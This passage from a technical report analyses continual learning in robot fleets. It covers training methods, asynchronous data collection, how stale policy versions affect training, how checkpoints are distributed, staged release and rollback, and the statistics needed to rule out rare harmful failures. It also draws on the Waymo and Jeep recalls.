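Success also depends heavily on the settings. Lowering ρ from 0.88 to 0.80 reduced the success rate to 70.8%, well below the starting policy, while raising ρ to 0.95 gave 82.5%. A company with a new task would not know the right value in advance and could make its robots worse while searching for it.

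With the largest fleet tested on each task, FERT raised average success across five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3%. It also beat RECAP on all five, by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but the comparison was unequal. For packing phones, RECAP had one round of training with 458 new episodes, while the 96-robot FERT run collected 9,834. The result supports FERT as a way to use a large fleet without continual corrections, but it is little evidence of which algorithm learns more from the same recordings.

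### Three hours of practice against 80 hours of demonstrations

All these methods assume that a robot's own experience is worth collecting. *SOP* tests this assumption most directly. Three hours of corrected practice raised success from about 57% to 80%, while another 80 hours of demonstrations added less than four percentage points.

The three hours are wall-clock time, and several robots were probably working at once. If there were four, as in the project's other small experiments, they produced up to 12 robot-hours. At 12 robot-hours, practice gained about 1.9 percentage points per robot-hour, roughly 40 times the gain of about 0.05 from demonstrations. The extra demonstrations covered laundry and boxes as well as groceries, so some were irrelevant if the test used only grocery tasks.

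This is strong evidence that practice is a better use of the next hour once a policy is half competent, but weaker evidence about building a policy from nothing. In the same project, models pretrained on more demonstrations also finished with higher success rates after practice. During practice, the robots typically handled about 70% of the objects that later appeared in the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with particular products.

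### Keeping old skills

A policy stores all its skills in the same parameters. If the cluster trains only on this week's recordings of laundry, the changes that improve folding can make the policy worse at tasks involving shelves. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep old recordings and mix them with the new ones.

*SOP* does this in two stages. Each of its *M* tasks first gets an equal share, 1/*M*, of the training examples, however many robots are working on it. Within each task, the share of examples that come from new robot experience is

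ω_on = exp(α*l*_on) / [exp(α*l*_on) + exp(*l*_off)]

where *l*_on is the policy's average error on new experience over the last 200 training steps, and *l*_off is the same for old demonstrations. In this formula α is a fixed number greater than 1, which gives the new experience extra weight. The share can never go below 20% or above 80%.

For example, if α = 2 and the error is 0.5 on new experience and 0.3 on old demonstrations, new experience makes up 67% of the task's examples. As the policy learns and its error on new experience falls to 0.1, that share drops to 48%. When both errors are very small, the formula gives an almost even split. Wang and colleagues use an even split throughout.

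The other protection is to change less of the model. During practice, *SOP* keeps the language layers fixed, while LWD keeps the part that interprets images and text fixed and adjusts only the part that produces movements. This limits the damage from a bad batch, but also what the robot can learn. For example, better movements won't help much if LWD's policy can't tell two similar bottles apart.

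Amin and colleagues instead start each round from the pretrained model and train on all the data collected for the task so far, because they found that this kept the policy from drifting over several rounds. This takes more compute than continuing from the latest checkpoint, and the resulting policy is specialized for one task.

FERT also trains a separate policy for each task. It doesn't carry over the human demonstrations and corrections from earlier stages, and it drops old successes from the pool as new ones arrive. That may be acceptable for a robot that only packs phones, but a household robot would need something closer to *SOP*'s mixture, or it might forget how to load the dishwasher after a month of doing only laundry.

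One policy shared among several tasks can perform almost as well as policies trained for each task separately. In *SOP*, RECAP policies trained for a single task succeeded in 86% of attempts at restocking an open cooler and 75% at restocking a freezer, while one policy trained on several tasks achieved 80% and 75%. Each figure is based on 50 attempts, so the gap on the cooler task is three attempts. However, the shared policy was still practising these tasks. The *SOP* team acknowledges that it is still an open question whether a fleet can keep adding skills for years without losing the ones it no longer practises.

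### What people still do

In all of these systems, people judge whether each episode succeeded and reset the scene for the next one. In HG-DAgger, RECAP and LWD, they can also step in to correct the robot. FERT does not need these corrections during practice, but only after HG-DAgger has produced a policy that succeeds fairly often.

Operators still had substantial work to do during the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The fleet finished 24 episodes a minute, and an operator had to label and reset each one. On average, 31 robots were not working at any moment. Dividing 31 by 24 gives a pause of about 1.3 minutes per episode, almost all of it unrelated to faults. If a person was busy for half of each pause, the fleet needed about 15 people working without a break.

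Most measures of a robot's performance leave out the work of these people. *SOP*'s figures for completed episodes per hour, for example, exclude the time operators spent resetting and preparing the scene. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but a company estimating the cost of a fleet has to add that time back.

Some of the resetting would disappear in ordinary use. Customers empty a shop's shelves and a family produces more laundry, so the robot gets new attempts without anyone arranging them. But when a robot breaks a glass, somebody still has to pick up the pieces, and that person may not want to label the failure afterwards. Labelling is therefore likely to be harder to remove than resetting.

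### Automatic labels and wrong ones

A learned reward model rates a robot's performance from a recording. Simple tasks don't need one, as Google's grasping robots showed by checking their own grasps, but judging whether a shirt is neatly folded is harder.

The value functions in RECAP and LWD already do part of this job. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the most likely value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 as a robot successfully made tea, but stopped at about 0.6 in a failed attempt. Ghasemipour and colleagues, whom *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites, go further by using a model that predicts how many steps remain before success. They use the prediction both as a reward and to detect success, so that a fleet can practise with limited supervision.

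However, a value function itself learns from human labels. It may judge new attempts well while they resemble the old ones, but each checkpoint changes how the robots behave, and therefore what the model has to judge. *SOP* lists learned rewards and automatic success detection as future work. For now, such models look able to reduce the number of labels people provide, but not to replace people altogether.

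Suppose a method trains the policy to copy successful episodes, and the reward model that selects them accepts every real success but also 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 95% of attempts, about 0.3% of the accepted episodes are failures. If it succeeds in 30% of attempts, about 10% are. Automatic labels are therefore least safe at the start of training, when the policy fails most often.

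Random mistakes may partly cancel out, but consistent ones don't. Suppose a camera can't show whether a plug is fully in its socket, so the model accepts every loose plug as a success. RECAP subtracts one point for each extra step. A robot that skips the final push finishes sooner, so the value function learns to rate skipping it as an advantage, and the policy gets faster but leaves more plugs loose.

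FERT could spread such a mistake in another way. Suppose one robot leaves a plug loose and the episode is wrongly labelled a success. Later, other robots do the same and their episodes are correctly labelled failures. FERT searches for the successful stretches that most resemble those failures, and the closest match is likely to be the mislabelled episode. It would then raise that episode's priority and train the whole fleet's shared policy on the error. Keeping the ten best matches reduces the harm if the other nine are real successes, but if the labelling mistake is common, mislabelled episodes could fill most of the ten places.

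Labels can also be accurate but leave out something that matters. Amin and colleagues set up a shirt-folding task in which the robot often left the collar facing down, and they counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot met that rule 97% of the time. If the label had ignored the collar, training would have had no signal for correcting it.

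Real rules can be very detailed. In the tests for *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot arranging flowers failed if it moved the vase by more than two centimetres, and one packing a phone failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds. A reward model has to detect violations of every such rule, or the policy may stop following the rules it misses.

A company that uses automatic labels can limit the risk by having people check a random sample of the accepted episodes. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. For a day like the 96-robot run, they would review about 3% of the episodes. The company would have to repeat the check as the policy changes, with extra attention to anything a camera can't easily see. It could also use a direct measurement where one exists, such as whether the phone is charging.

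## Keeping robots and the training cluster in step

The simplest schedule for a fleet is to work in rounds. Every robot finishes one episode, the cluster updates the policy, and all the robots start again with the new version. Systems that train in simulation often work this way. Zang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *USER* that rounds suit physical robots badly, because the robots stand still when training falls behind and nobody can speed up the real world to recover the lost time.

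Rounds also tend to take longer as the fleet grows, because each one ends only when the slowest robot finishes. Suppose each robot has a 2% chance of a long delay in any round, perhaps because its battery is low or nobody has reset its table. With ten robots, about 18% of rounds would include a long delay, compared with about 86% for a fleet of 96.

### How robots collect without waiting

In asynchronous collection, the robots and the training cluster each work at their own pace. In *SOP*, for example, each robot stores its episode locally, uploads it at the end, and switches checkpoints only between episodes, so it never waits for another robot.

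A message queue lets the robot and the training cluster work independently. After each upload to shared storage, the robot posts a short notice to the queue, which holds it until the cluster is ready. The cluster then adds the episode to its index and loads the images only when it needs them for training. It publishes new parameters every 25 training steps.

If the network fails, the robot keeps working with its old policy and the notices wait. The storage accepts only complete episodes, so the cluster never trains on a partial recording. A new robot can join by connecting to the queue.

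A checkpoint reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, but a robot that has just started folding a shirt may take up to 500 seconds to finish. Waiting for the episode to end can therefore delay an update more than sending the checkpoint does.

Systems differ in how much of the shared store they keep in memory. *SOP* keeps only a light index there, which allows a very large pool. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains from episodes held in memory, which avoids reading from disk but needs about 158 GB per training worker for the images alone. Each worker also saves its new episodes to disk after every eighth episode, so a crash loses only those that arrived since the last save. Zang and colleagues write everything to disk and also keep recent recordings in memory.

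### A day of faults

The 96-robot run started at 10:37 and ended at 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The fleet completed 9,834 episodes. Each robot completed between 45 and 222, and their median episode lengths ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 minutes, so the robots would have fallen out of step even without breakdowns.

The team recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Computer or network problems started 19 of them, hardware problems started nine, and in the other two the robot wasn't ready, for example because it was switched off. Some incidents affected several robots at once. If incidents that began within two minutes of each other are counted as one event, there were 19 events, or one every 22 minutes on average.

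These faults took up 8.3 of the fleet's 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%. That figure may be slightly low, because four robots ran out of memory at 17:17 and never resumed operating, and the incident times may not cover all the time they missed. Including all of it would raise the loss to about 2%. Even then, faults took up far less time than the ordinary pauses that left about a third of the robots idle at any moment.

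The losses stayed small because the system restarted only what had failed. At 11:24, for example, robot 20 lost contact with a motion sensor in its base. It was collecting data again at 11:37, after an 11-minute restart, while the other robots carried on.

If the policy runs on a server, the server may still be computing movements for an old image when the robot program restarts after a failure. If those movements arrive after the restart, the robot could act on an outdated scene, and the recording would pair the new image with the wrong movements. To prevent this, the system gives the robot program a new ID each time it restarts. Every reply carries the ID of the program that requested it, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one.

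An inference server that fails can reload the current policy, but a training worker could lose hours of progress, so it saves checkpoints regularly and resumes from the latest one. While it recovers, the robots keep working with the current policy, and their new episodes wait in the queue.

Software can't repair everything. After seven of the 30 incidents, the affected robot did not return before the run ended. The run lasted only one day, too short to show how often worn joints or ageing batteries would stop a fleet over a year.

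### What waiting would have cost

The team used the recorded length of each episode and pause to calculate how many episodes the 96 robots would have completed under other rules, including synchronous rounds, which it never ran.

| How the fleet operates | Episodes, compared with the real run | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots work independently and restart separately | 100% (9,834) | Measured |
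| Whole fleet restarts after each fault event, taking 2 minutes | 92% | Replayed |
| Same, taking 5 minutes | 86% | Replayed |
| Same, taking 10 minutes | 74% | Replayed |
| Synchronous rounds | 33% | Replayed |
| Synchronous rounds, with typical pauses in place of faults | 42% | Replayed |
| Synchronous rounds, with typical pauses throughout | 78% | Replayed |

In the replay, a typical round took 9.3 minutes, while a robot working independently needed about 4.1 minutes for an episode and the pause after it. Faults account for only nine points of the 67-point loss. Other unusually long pauses, such as slow resets, account for 36, and ordinary differences between robots and episodes account for the remaining 22. More reliable robots would therefore not be enough to make rounds efficient.

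The 33% figure, though, is for rounds that wait for every robot to finish. A practical system could start the next round once 90% of the robots had finished, which would avoid much of the waiting. The replay also leaves out the time needed to update the policy, and this omission favours rounds. But it counts only episodes, so it can't show whether fewer episodes from a fresher policy would have taught the robots more.

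Restarting everything after each fault becomes impractical in a larger fleet. The team estimates the share of time left for collecting as

available time = 1/(1 + *N*λ*t*)

where *N* is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot, and *t* is the restart time. At the measured rate of 0.0288 events per robot-hour, a ten-minute restart leaves 68.5% of the time for 96 robots but only 16.9% for 1,024. Restarting robots separately should keep the loss near 1.3% at either size, provided that fault rates stay the same. But this estimate leaves out shared failures. If the cloud link had broken, all 96 robots would have stopped, because none carried its own policy.

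### Old experience and mixed versions

In asynchronous collection, robots keep recording with older versions of the policy, which researchers call stale, while the cluster improves it. Suppose the policy has learned to close a phone box, but half the cluster's recordings still show an older version dropping the lid. The cluster may then use training time on a problem that training has already fixed, and have few examples of the mistakes the policy makes now.

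If the cluster sends out new parameters every *S* training steps, a robot's policy is on average

(*S* − 1)/2

steps behind, as *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) calculates for language models. That is 12 steps for *SOP*, with *S* = 25, and about 250 for the 96-robot system, with *S* = 500. Delivery time and unfinished episodes add to the lag. The number of steps is only a rough guide, since some steps change the policy more than others.

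Recordings also age in the shared pool. In the 96-robot system, each training worker keeps the latest 350,000 steps of successful experience, or about 100 phone-packing episodes. There is one worker for every four robots, and each robot finishes an episode about every four minutes. Even if every episode succeeded, the pool would go back about 100 minutes and contain recordings from several versions.

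One correction is to weight each example by

π_new(*a* | *o*)/π_old(*a* | *o*)

which is the current policy's probability of choosing the recorded movement *a* after observation *o*, divided by the old policy's probability. An example counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to make that choice. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on training a language model, keeps these weights between 0.2 and 5, so that no example dominates, and accepts data at most one training step old.

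Such a strict limit would be hard to apply to a robot fleet, because replacing a discarded phone-packing episode takes minutes of robot time. Calculating the probabilities also takes a lot of compute for a flow policy. Imitating successful movements avoids that calculation, and a good movement is still worth copying whichever version of the policy produced it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a looser limit of 128 small training updates for VLAs in *JoyNexus*, but they tested it only in simulators.

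Even mild staleness can do some harm. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, in language models of three sizes, asynchronous training without correction for staleness lowered average benchmark scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points. For robots, this seems a small loss compared with losing half the episodes or more, though a result from language models is only loose evidence about robots.

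Every recording needs a label showing which model version produced it. Otherwise, if the fleet's success rate rises after a release, an engineer might not know whether the improvement came from robots that had installed it. The problem is worse with home robots, which may be many versions behind after being switched off for a month.

*Physical AI* warns that returning to an earlier version requires restoring a compatible configuration as well as the old parameters. The 96-robot project, for example, crops camera images differently for each task and uses statistics from the training data to convert the model's outputs into joint movements. If a new release changed the crop and a robot restored only the old parameters, the old policy would receive images framed differently from those it was trained on.

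### Why faster updating is not always better

If stale experience is harmful, more frequent updates should help. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested this with 16 robots packing phones. The starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. The values in the last column are calculated for the full 10,000 steps in each run's training schedule, so they are upper limits for any run that stopped sooner.

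| Training steps between updates | Successful attempts | Success rate | New versions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 of 120 | 75.0% | 100 |
| 500 | 104 of 120 | 86.7% | 20 |
| 1,500 | 96 of 120 | 80.0% | 6 |

If the two policies were equally good, a difference as large as the one between 100 and 500 steps would appear by chance about one time in 50. The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps is much less certain, since one that large would appear by chance about one time in six. These calculations account for chance in testing but not in training, so a second training run with the same setting might have produced a different result.

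With an interval of 1,500 steps, the robots received few new versions, so they mostly recorded the behaviour of outdated ones. The poor result at 100 steps is harder to explain, but the team suggests that too little experience accumulates under each version. *Physical AI* reports a similar finding from *USER*, where more frequent updates did not always speed up learning, partly because each update changes the data the robots collect.

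Updates in the middle of an episode may also have contributed. The runs took seven to eight hours, so 100 steps lasted at least four minutes and 500 steps at least 21. If the cloud servers switched versions as soon as new parameters arrived, up to about three-quarters of three-minute episodes would have changed policy partway through with updates every 100 steps, compared with at most 15% with updates every 500. A server could avoid this by keeping the old version loaded until the episodes that started with it finish, which would take another 6 GB of memory for a 3-billion-parameter model.

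Frequent updates also use computing power. Zang and colleagues note that copying parameters directly between GPUs occupies some of the processors that run the policy, so their software limits how many processors the transfer can use.

*SOP* updated every 25 steps and still learned well, but steps in different systems aren't equivalent. *SOP* also mixed new experience with a fixed set of demonstrations, which may have steadied the training, and its robots changed version only between episodes. *SOP* did not test other intervals. Designers should therefore test the interval in their own systems, since the 500-step result comes from one task and one fleet size.

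### Sending the new policy to every robot

The 96 robots had nothing to download, because their policy ran on GPUs in the same cluster that trained it. A fleet with onboard policies has to send every robot a copy. For a 3-billion-parameter model, which takes up 6 GB at two bytes per parameter, the download takes

6 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 Mbps = 480 seconds, or 8 minutes

An eight-minute download is no trouble overnight, but a home robot that fetched a full checkpoint every eight minutes would use the whole 100 Mbps connection all day. Sending one release to a million robots would transfer 6 petabytes. At the download prices Chen and colleagues reported for robot data, that would cost roughly $120,000 to $1 million, or 12 cents to a dollar per robot. Daily releases would cost about $40 to $380 per robot each year, before any discount.

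The cluster can send much less if it trains only part of the model. *SOP* leaves its language layers unchanged, so it sends only about 780 MB. Sun and colleagues go further and export only the module that produces movements.

A low-rank adapter is smaller still. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of changing every number in a matrix *W*, the cluster trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the robot uses

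*W*_new = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or one sixty-fourth as many. The robot can add *BA* to *W* once after the download, so its policy runs as fast as before.

| What each robot downloads | Size | Time at 100 Mbps | Total for a million robots |
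|---|---|---|---|
| Full 3-billion-parameter model | 6 GB | 8 minutes | 6 PB |
| *SOP*'s partial checkpoint | 780 MB | 62 seconds | 780 TB |
| Movement module with 300 million parameters | 600 MB | 48 seconds | 600 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter, if every matrix shrinks 64-fold | 94 MB | 8 seconds | 94 TB |

An adapter can change each matrix only in a limited number of directions, which may be too few to learn a very different skill. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* sends only adapters to the computers that run its language models, but *SOP* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* did not test adapters on their robots.

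An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on. For robots that are often offline, it is safer for each new adapter to contain all the changes since that base model, because a robot that has missed ten updates then needs only the latest one. If each adapter contained only the changes since the previous one, the robot would need all ten in the right order.

### Minutes, nights or weeks

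*SOP* shows that a company can update a small fleet within minutes, at least during a short experiment. Public information about commercial fleets is much vaguer. The clearest example is the nightly schedule Sacra reports for Dyna Robotics.

Walden Robotics, which separated from Toyota Research Institute in January 2026, has had robots working full factory shifts since May. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, quotes its co-founder Adrien Gaidon as saying that its machines "continuously learn from deployment". CoreWeave's *Rapidly Deploying Useful General-Purpose Robots at Walden Robotics* (2026), the summary of a company talk, describes autonomy that "improves continuously" with deployment data and human feedback. Neither source gives an update interval. A company that records data all day and releases a new policy every few weeks could use the same words, so a buyer should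 ask how long a correction takes to reach the robots.

A working fleet probably gets most of the benefit of more frequent updates by moving from weekly to nightly releases. Suppose each robot makes 100 attempts a day, and a new policy would cut its failures from ten a day to five. If improvements become ready at random times, they wait half an update interval on average. Weekly releases would then lead to about 17 avoidable failures per robot for each improvement, and nightly releases to two or three. Updating every 20 minutes would prevent only the two or three that remain with nightly releases.

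Faster cycles are more useful during a dedicated training session, when supervisors might otherwise correct the same mistake all afternoon.

A large commercial fleet is unlikely to run short of new experience between releases. In the test with 500 steps between updates, 16 robots would have finished about 80 phone-packing episodes in 21 minutes. At the same pace, 1,000 robots would finish that many in 20 seconds. Checking a new policy before release is therefore more likely to limit how often such a fleet can update.

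## Testing an update before every robot runs it

Robots that share a policy also share its faults. If a checkpoint stacks jars badly, robots will break jars in every shop that uses it. Frequent updates add to the danger because the next checkpoint may arrive before anyone has found the fault in the current one.

Driverless cars already have this problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes how this change interacted with an older feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a car stopped for a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All 3,067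 cars with the release had the fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. Corrected software reached the last car on 17 November, two months after the broad release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The case shows how long a fault can last in a fleet that its operator owns and watches closely. It isn't evidence that fleet learning caused the fault, because the filing doesn't say whether the change came from retraining on fleet data.

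### From recordings to the whole fleet

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends releasing a learned controller in stages, from tests on recorded data to a limited release with a tested rollback procedure. The table adapts those stages to robots.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the new policy processes old recordings | Damaged files, wrong image crops, some lost skills | The consequences of its own movements |
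| Simulation | Collisions and situations too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as cloth or friction |
| Shadow mode: the new policy runs silently while the old one controls the robot | Odd choices in today's surroundings | Whether those choices would have worked |
| Held-out robots: operators test robots that supplied no training data | Real failures, and dependence on the training robots | Rare events, unusual rooms and hardware |
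| Staged release to a small part of the fleet | Changes in the success rate during real work | Very rare or seasonal events |
| Monitoring after full release | Faults that appear later | Harm that no sensor records and nobody reports |
| Rollback to the old version | Nothing, but it limits further harm | Damage already done |

Replay takes few resources, but the recorded scene always follows the old policy's movements. If the new policy would have knocked over a carton at step 10, the recording still shows the carton upright at step 11. Replay therefore can't show how small errors grow as the robot drifts into unfamiliar scenes.

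Shadow mode has the same weakness, although its images are fresher. The policies can also disagree without either being wrong, since both movements might work. Running both takes more computing. On a Jetson Thor, π0.5 needs 144 ms per chunk, so at two chunks a second, one copy keeps the GPU busy 29% of the time and two copies 58%. A fleet that uploads its images could instead run the new policy on each day's recordings in the data centre, but this wouldn't show whether the policy runs fast enough onboard.

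A robot has only one set of motors, so an old and a new policy can't both control it at once, the way a website can serve two versions to different visitors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) therefore runs the new policy as a shadow policy in a simulator alongside the real robot, so that its movements have consequences only in simulation.

Physical testing starts on held-out robots, which supplied no training data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators tested each policy 120 times per task, 60 times on each of two held-out robots. This guards against a policy that works only on the robots it was trained on, but two robots can't represent a large fleet. If 5% of robots had a hardware quirk that broke the policy, two robots chosen at random would include an affected one only about 10% of the time.

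A company staging a release needs to know exactly what it is releasing. *Physical AI* gives the example of a new policy for robots that open vials. The release list covers the model's parameters, image processing, movement scaling, controller settings, firmware and supported hardware, and links each robot to its own checked calibration. Robots still on the old release run alongside the updated ones for comparison. Without them, an engineer might blame the new policy for failures caused by a week of unusually stiff caps.

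This comparison can detect much smaller changes than a laboratory test. Suppose the old policy fails in 5% of attempts and the new one in 6%. A company would need about 8,100 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each robot makes 100 attempts a day, 81 robots on each version would collect enough data in one day, provided that someone labels the results correctly. The company should also count the time people spend on recoveries, because robots that succeed more often can still get less work done if their failures take longer to clear up.

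Rollback is a poor substitute for testing before release. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes an experiment that fed deliberately worsened versions of a robot skill into an update process. Deployed performance did not drop when the process checked each version on held-out cases before release. Another arm of the experiment released every version and restored the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below its recent median. That rule missed some bad versions, mostly in one of four runs, where it detected none. For a policy that normally succeeds 98% of the time, the same rule would not trigger until success fell to about 83%, when failures would be about eight times as frequent.

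Robots should keep the last good version onboard and ready to use, because a robot that has to download it again could be stuck with the faulty one. *Physical AI* recommends checking the calibration and running a short physical test after a rollback, before the robot returns to work. It also points out that a rollback can't recover a spilled sample.

### What 118 successes in 120 attempts can establish

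After training with 96 robots, the phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, or 98.3%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with a result like this. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses it for its own robot experiments, gives the formula as

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

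where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.983 and *n* = 120, the interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could therefore be 0.5% or nearly 6%. For a robot that makes 100 attempts a day, that is the difference between one failure every two days and six a day. Smaller tests reveal even less: ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

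The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and robot attempts often aren't. A slightly misaligned camera can affect all 60 attempts on one robot. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, warns that treating related jobs as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the outcomes on each robot had a correlation of 0.05, which is small. The number of independent attempts that 120 are worth would be

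120 / (1 + 59 × 0.05) ≈ 30

and the lower end of the interval would fall from 94% to about 86%. More robots and more rooms would help more than further attempts on the same two machines. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the test included, not on how many times the robot tried each.

Better test design can reduce the number of attempts needed. In a sequential test, the evaluator checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough, under rules that account for the repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method that needs up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which record how far the robot got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites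 a comparison that took 80 attempts with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with graded ones. These savings apply to measuring ordinary performance, not to detecting rare failures, such as a usually reliable policy closing the robot's gripper on a child's hand.

### Counting rare harm

If a harmful event has probability *q* in each attempt, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

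*q* ≈ 3/*n*

A run of 120 attempts without a failure therefore only shows that the failure rate is probably below 2.5%. The table shows how many failure-free attempts are needed to rule out lower rates, and how long they would take at the pace of the 96-robot run. That fleet completed about 24 episodes a minute, or 9,834 in a working day of just under seven hours.

| Rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Time for 96 robots |
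|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 working days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 31 working days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 305 working days |

If one harmful event occurred while the company was testing for a rate below one in 100,000, it would need about 474,000 attempts in total instead of 300,000, without a second event.

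Even a rate of one harmful event in 100,000 attempts would mean 1,000 harmful events a day across a million home robots that each made 100 attempts a day. The fleet would also make 300,000 attempts within minutes, so a company could gather the evidence quickly by releasing the policy to everyone, but it would be testing the policy on its customers.

Continual updating makes the problem harder because each episode counts only toward the version of the policy that ran it. If the 96 robots received a new version every 20 minutes, they would complete about 480 episodes with each. If all 480 were free of harm, the true rate of harm could still be 0.6%. With nightly updates, the robots could rule out rates above about one in 3,300, but they could not rule out a rate of one in 100,000 however many years they ran.

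Consecutive versions are usually similar, so old evidence has some value. However, adding up attempts across versions assumes that no update introduced a new danger, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before the August release, but those miles contained no warning about how the new predictions would interact with the older feature.

Frequent releases also give testers more chances to miss a fault. If each release had a 1% chance of having a serious fault that the tests miss, a company that released every night would have a 97% chance of at least one such fault in a year. With monthly releases, the chance would be 11%.

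### Keeping evidence valid across updates

The best response to this problem is to put safety limits outside the learned policy. A separate program or circuit on the robot can cap its speed and force, keep its arm within a fixed area and stop it when someone comes too close. Retraining doesn't change this layer, so evidence about it still applies when the policy is updated.

The limiter also reduces the number of attempts needed. If the policy commands a dangerous movement in at most one attempt in 1,000, and the limiter fails to block at most one such movement in 100, harm occurs in at most one attempt in 100,000. By the rule above, a company could support the two figures with 3,000 attempts without a dangerous movement and 300 successful blocks, instead of 300,000 attempts. However, the 300 blocked movements must resemble the dangerous movements that the next policy will make, because a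 limiter tested on fast swings may not stop a slow, steady squeeze.

A robot can also cause harm while staying within the limits. For example, it can put bleach in a drinks bottle slowly and gently. In the school-bus case, Waymo says its cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout. Those systems may have prevented injuries, but they didn't stop the cars from passing the buses.

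Reusing tests also carries knowledge from one version to the next. Each failure in the field becomes a permanent test, which every later checkpoint must pass in simulation or on a test robot. These tests protect well against old faults, as long as they cover enough variations. *RoboLineage* (2026) compares each candidate with the policy it came from and records the evidence for releasing it, holding it back, returning to an old version or collecting more data. A person still has to confirm the release.

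Waymo's experience on freeways suggests how hard that is. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*) after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued another recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes. How a car performs in a test that reproduces one construction site may not be a good predictor of how it handles the next. Developers can also tune a policy until it passes a fixed set of tests without making it safer elsewhere, so a company should keep some tests away from the training team and replace them regularly.

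The simplest solution is to train all day but choose only one candidate a month to test and release. With 100 test robots making 100 attempts a day, a company could complete 300,000 attempts in 30 days. But customers would wait longer for improvements. In the earlier example, releasing weekly instead of nightly caused about 15 avoidable failures per robot for each improvement, and releasing monthly would cause more.

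Delaying an update to test it makes sense if the delay leads to dropped socks and the testing could prevent a rare burn. It makes less sense when the update itself fixes something dangerous. Updates within seconds, as in *SOP*, are reasonable at a site where supervisors watch the robots and can stop them, but a robot working unsupervised in a home should run a version that has been through the slower testing.

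### Faulty updates and insecure ones

An update can cause damage even if it doesn't change the software that controls movement. WardsAuto reported that some Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids lost power after their owners installed new infotainment software on 10 October 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) explains that communication between the vehicle's connectivity module and its hybrid controller could fail, causing the controller to reset while the vehicle was moving. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles.

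By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints from owners. The manufacturer opened its investigation that day, and as of the next day it knew of no accidents or injuries. No learned policy was involved, but a new camera driver or Wi-Fi program on a robot can be as dangerous as a new checkpoint and needs the same staged release.

Both the Jeep software and Waymo's August release were genuine updates from the manufacturer. Robots usually guard against fake updates by checking a file's digital signature before installing it. The signature shows who sent the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the file is safe.

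An attacker might also offer the robot an old, genuine version with a known security flaw, so robots should refuse older software by default. That conflicts with rollback unless the manufacturer signs an up-to-date list of the versions a robot may return to.

The upload path also needs protection. Someone who controlled a few robots could upload false recordings to try to teach the whole fleet bad behavior, and wrong success labels could accidentally have a similar effect. If the cluster tracks which robot supplied each episode, engineers can limit how much any one robot contributes and remove its recordings later.

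A single security flaw can expose every robot in a fleet with a shared design, just as a faulty policy can. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile-data connection. In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots that could give someone nearby full control of a robot and let an attack spread from one robot to another.

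### The law on machines that change after sale

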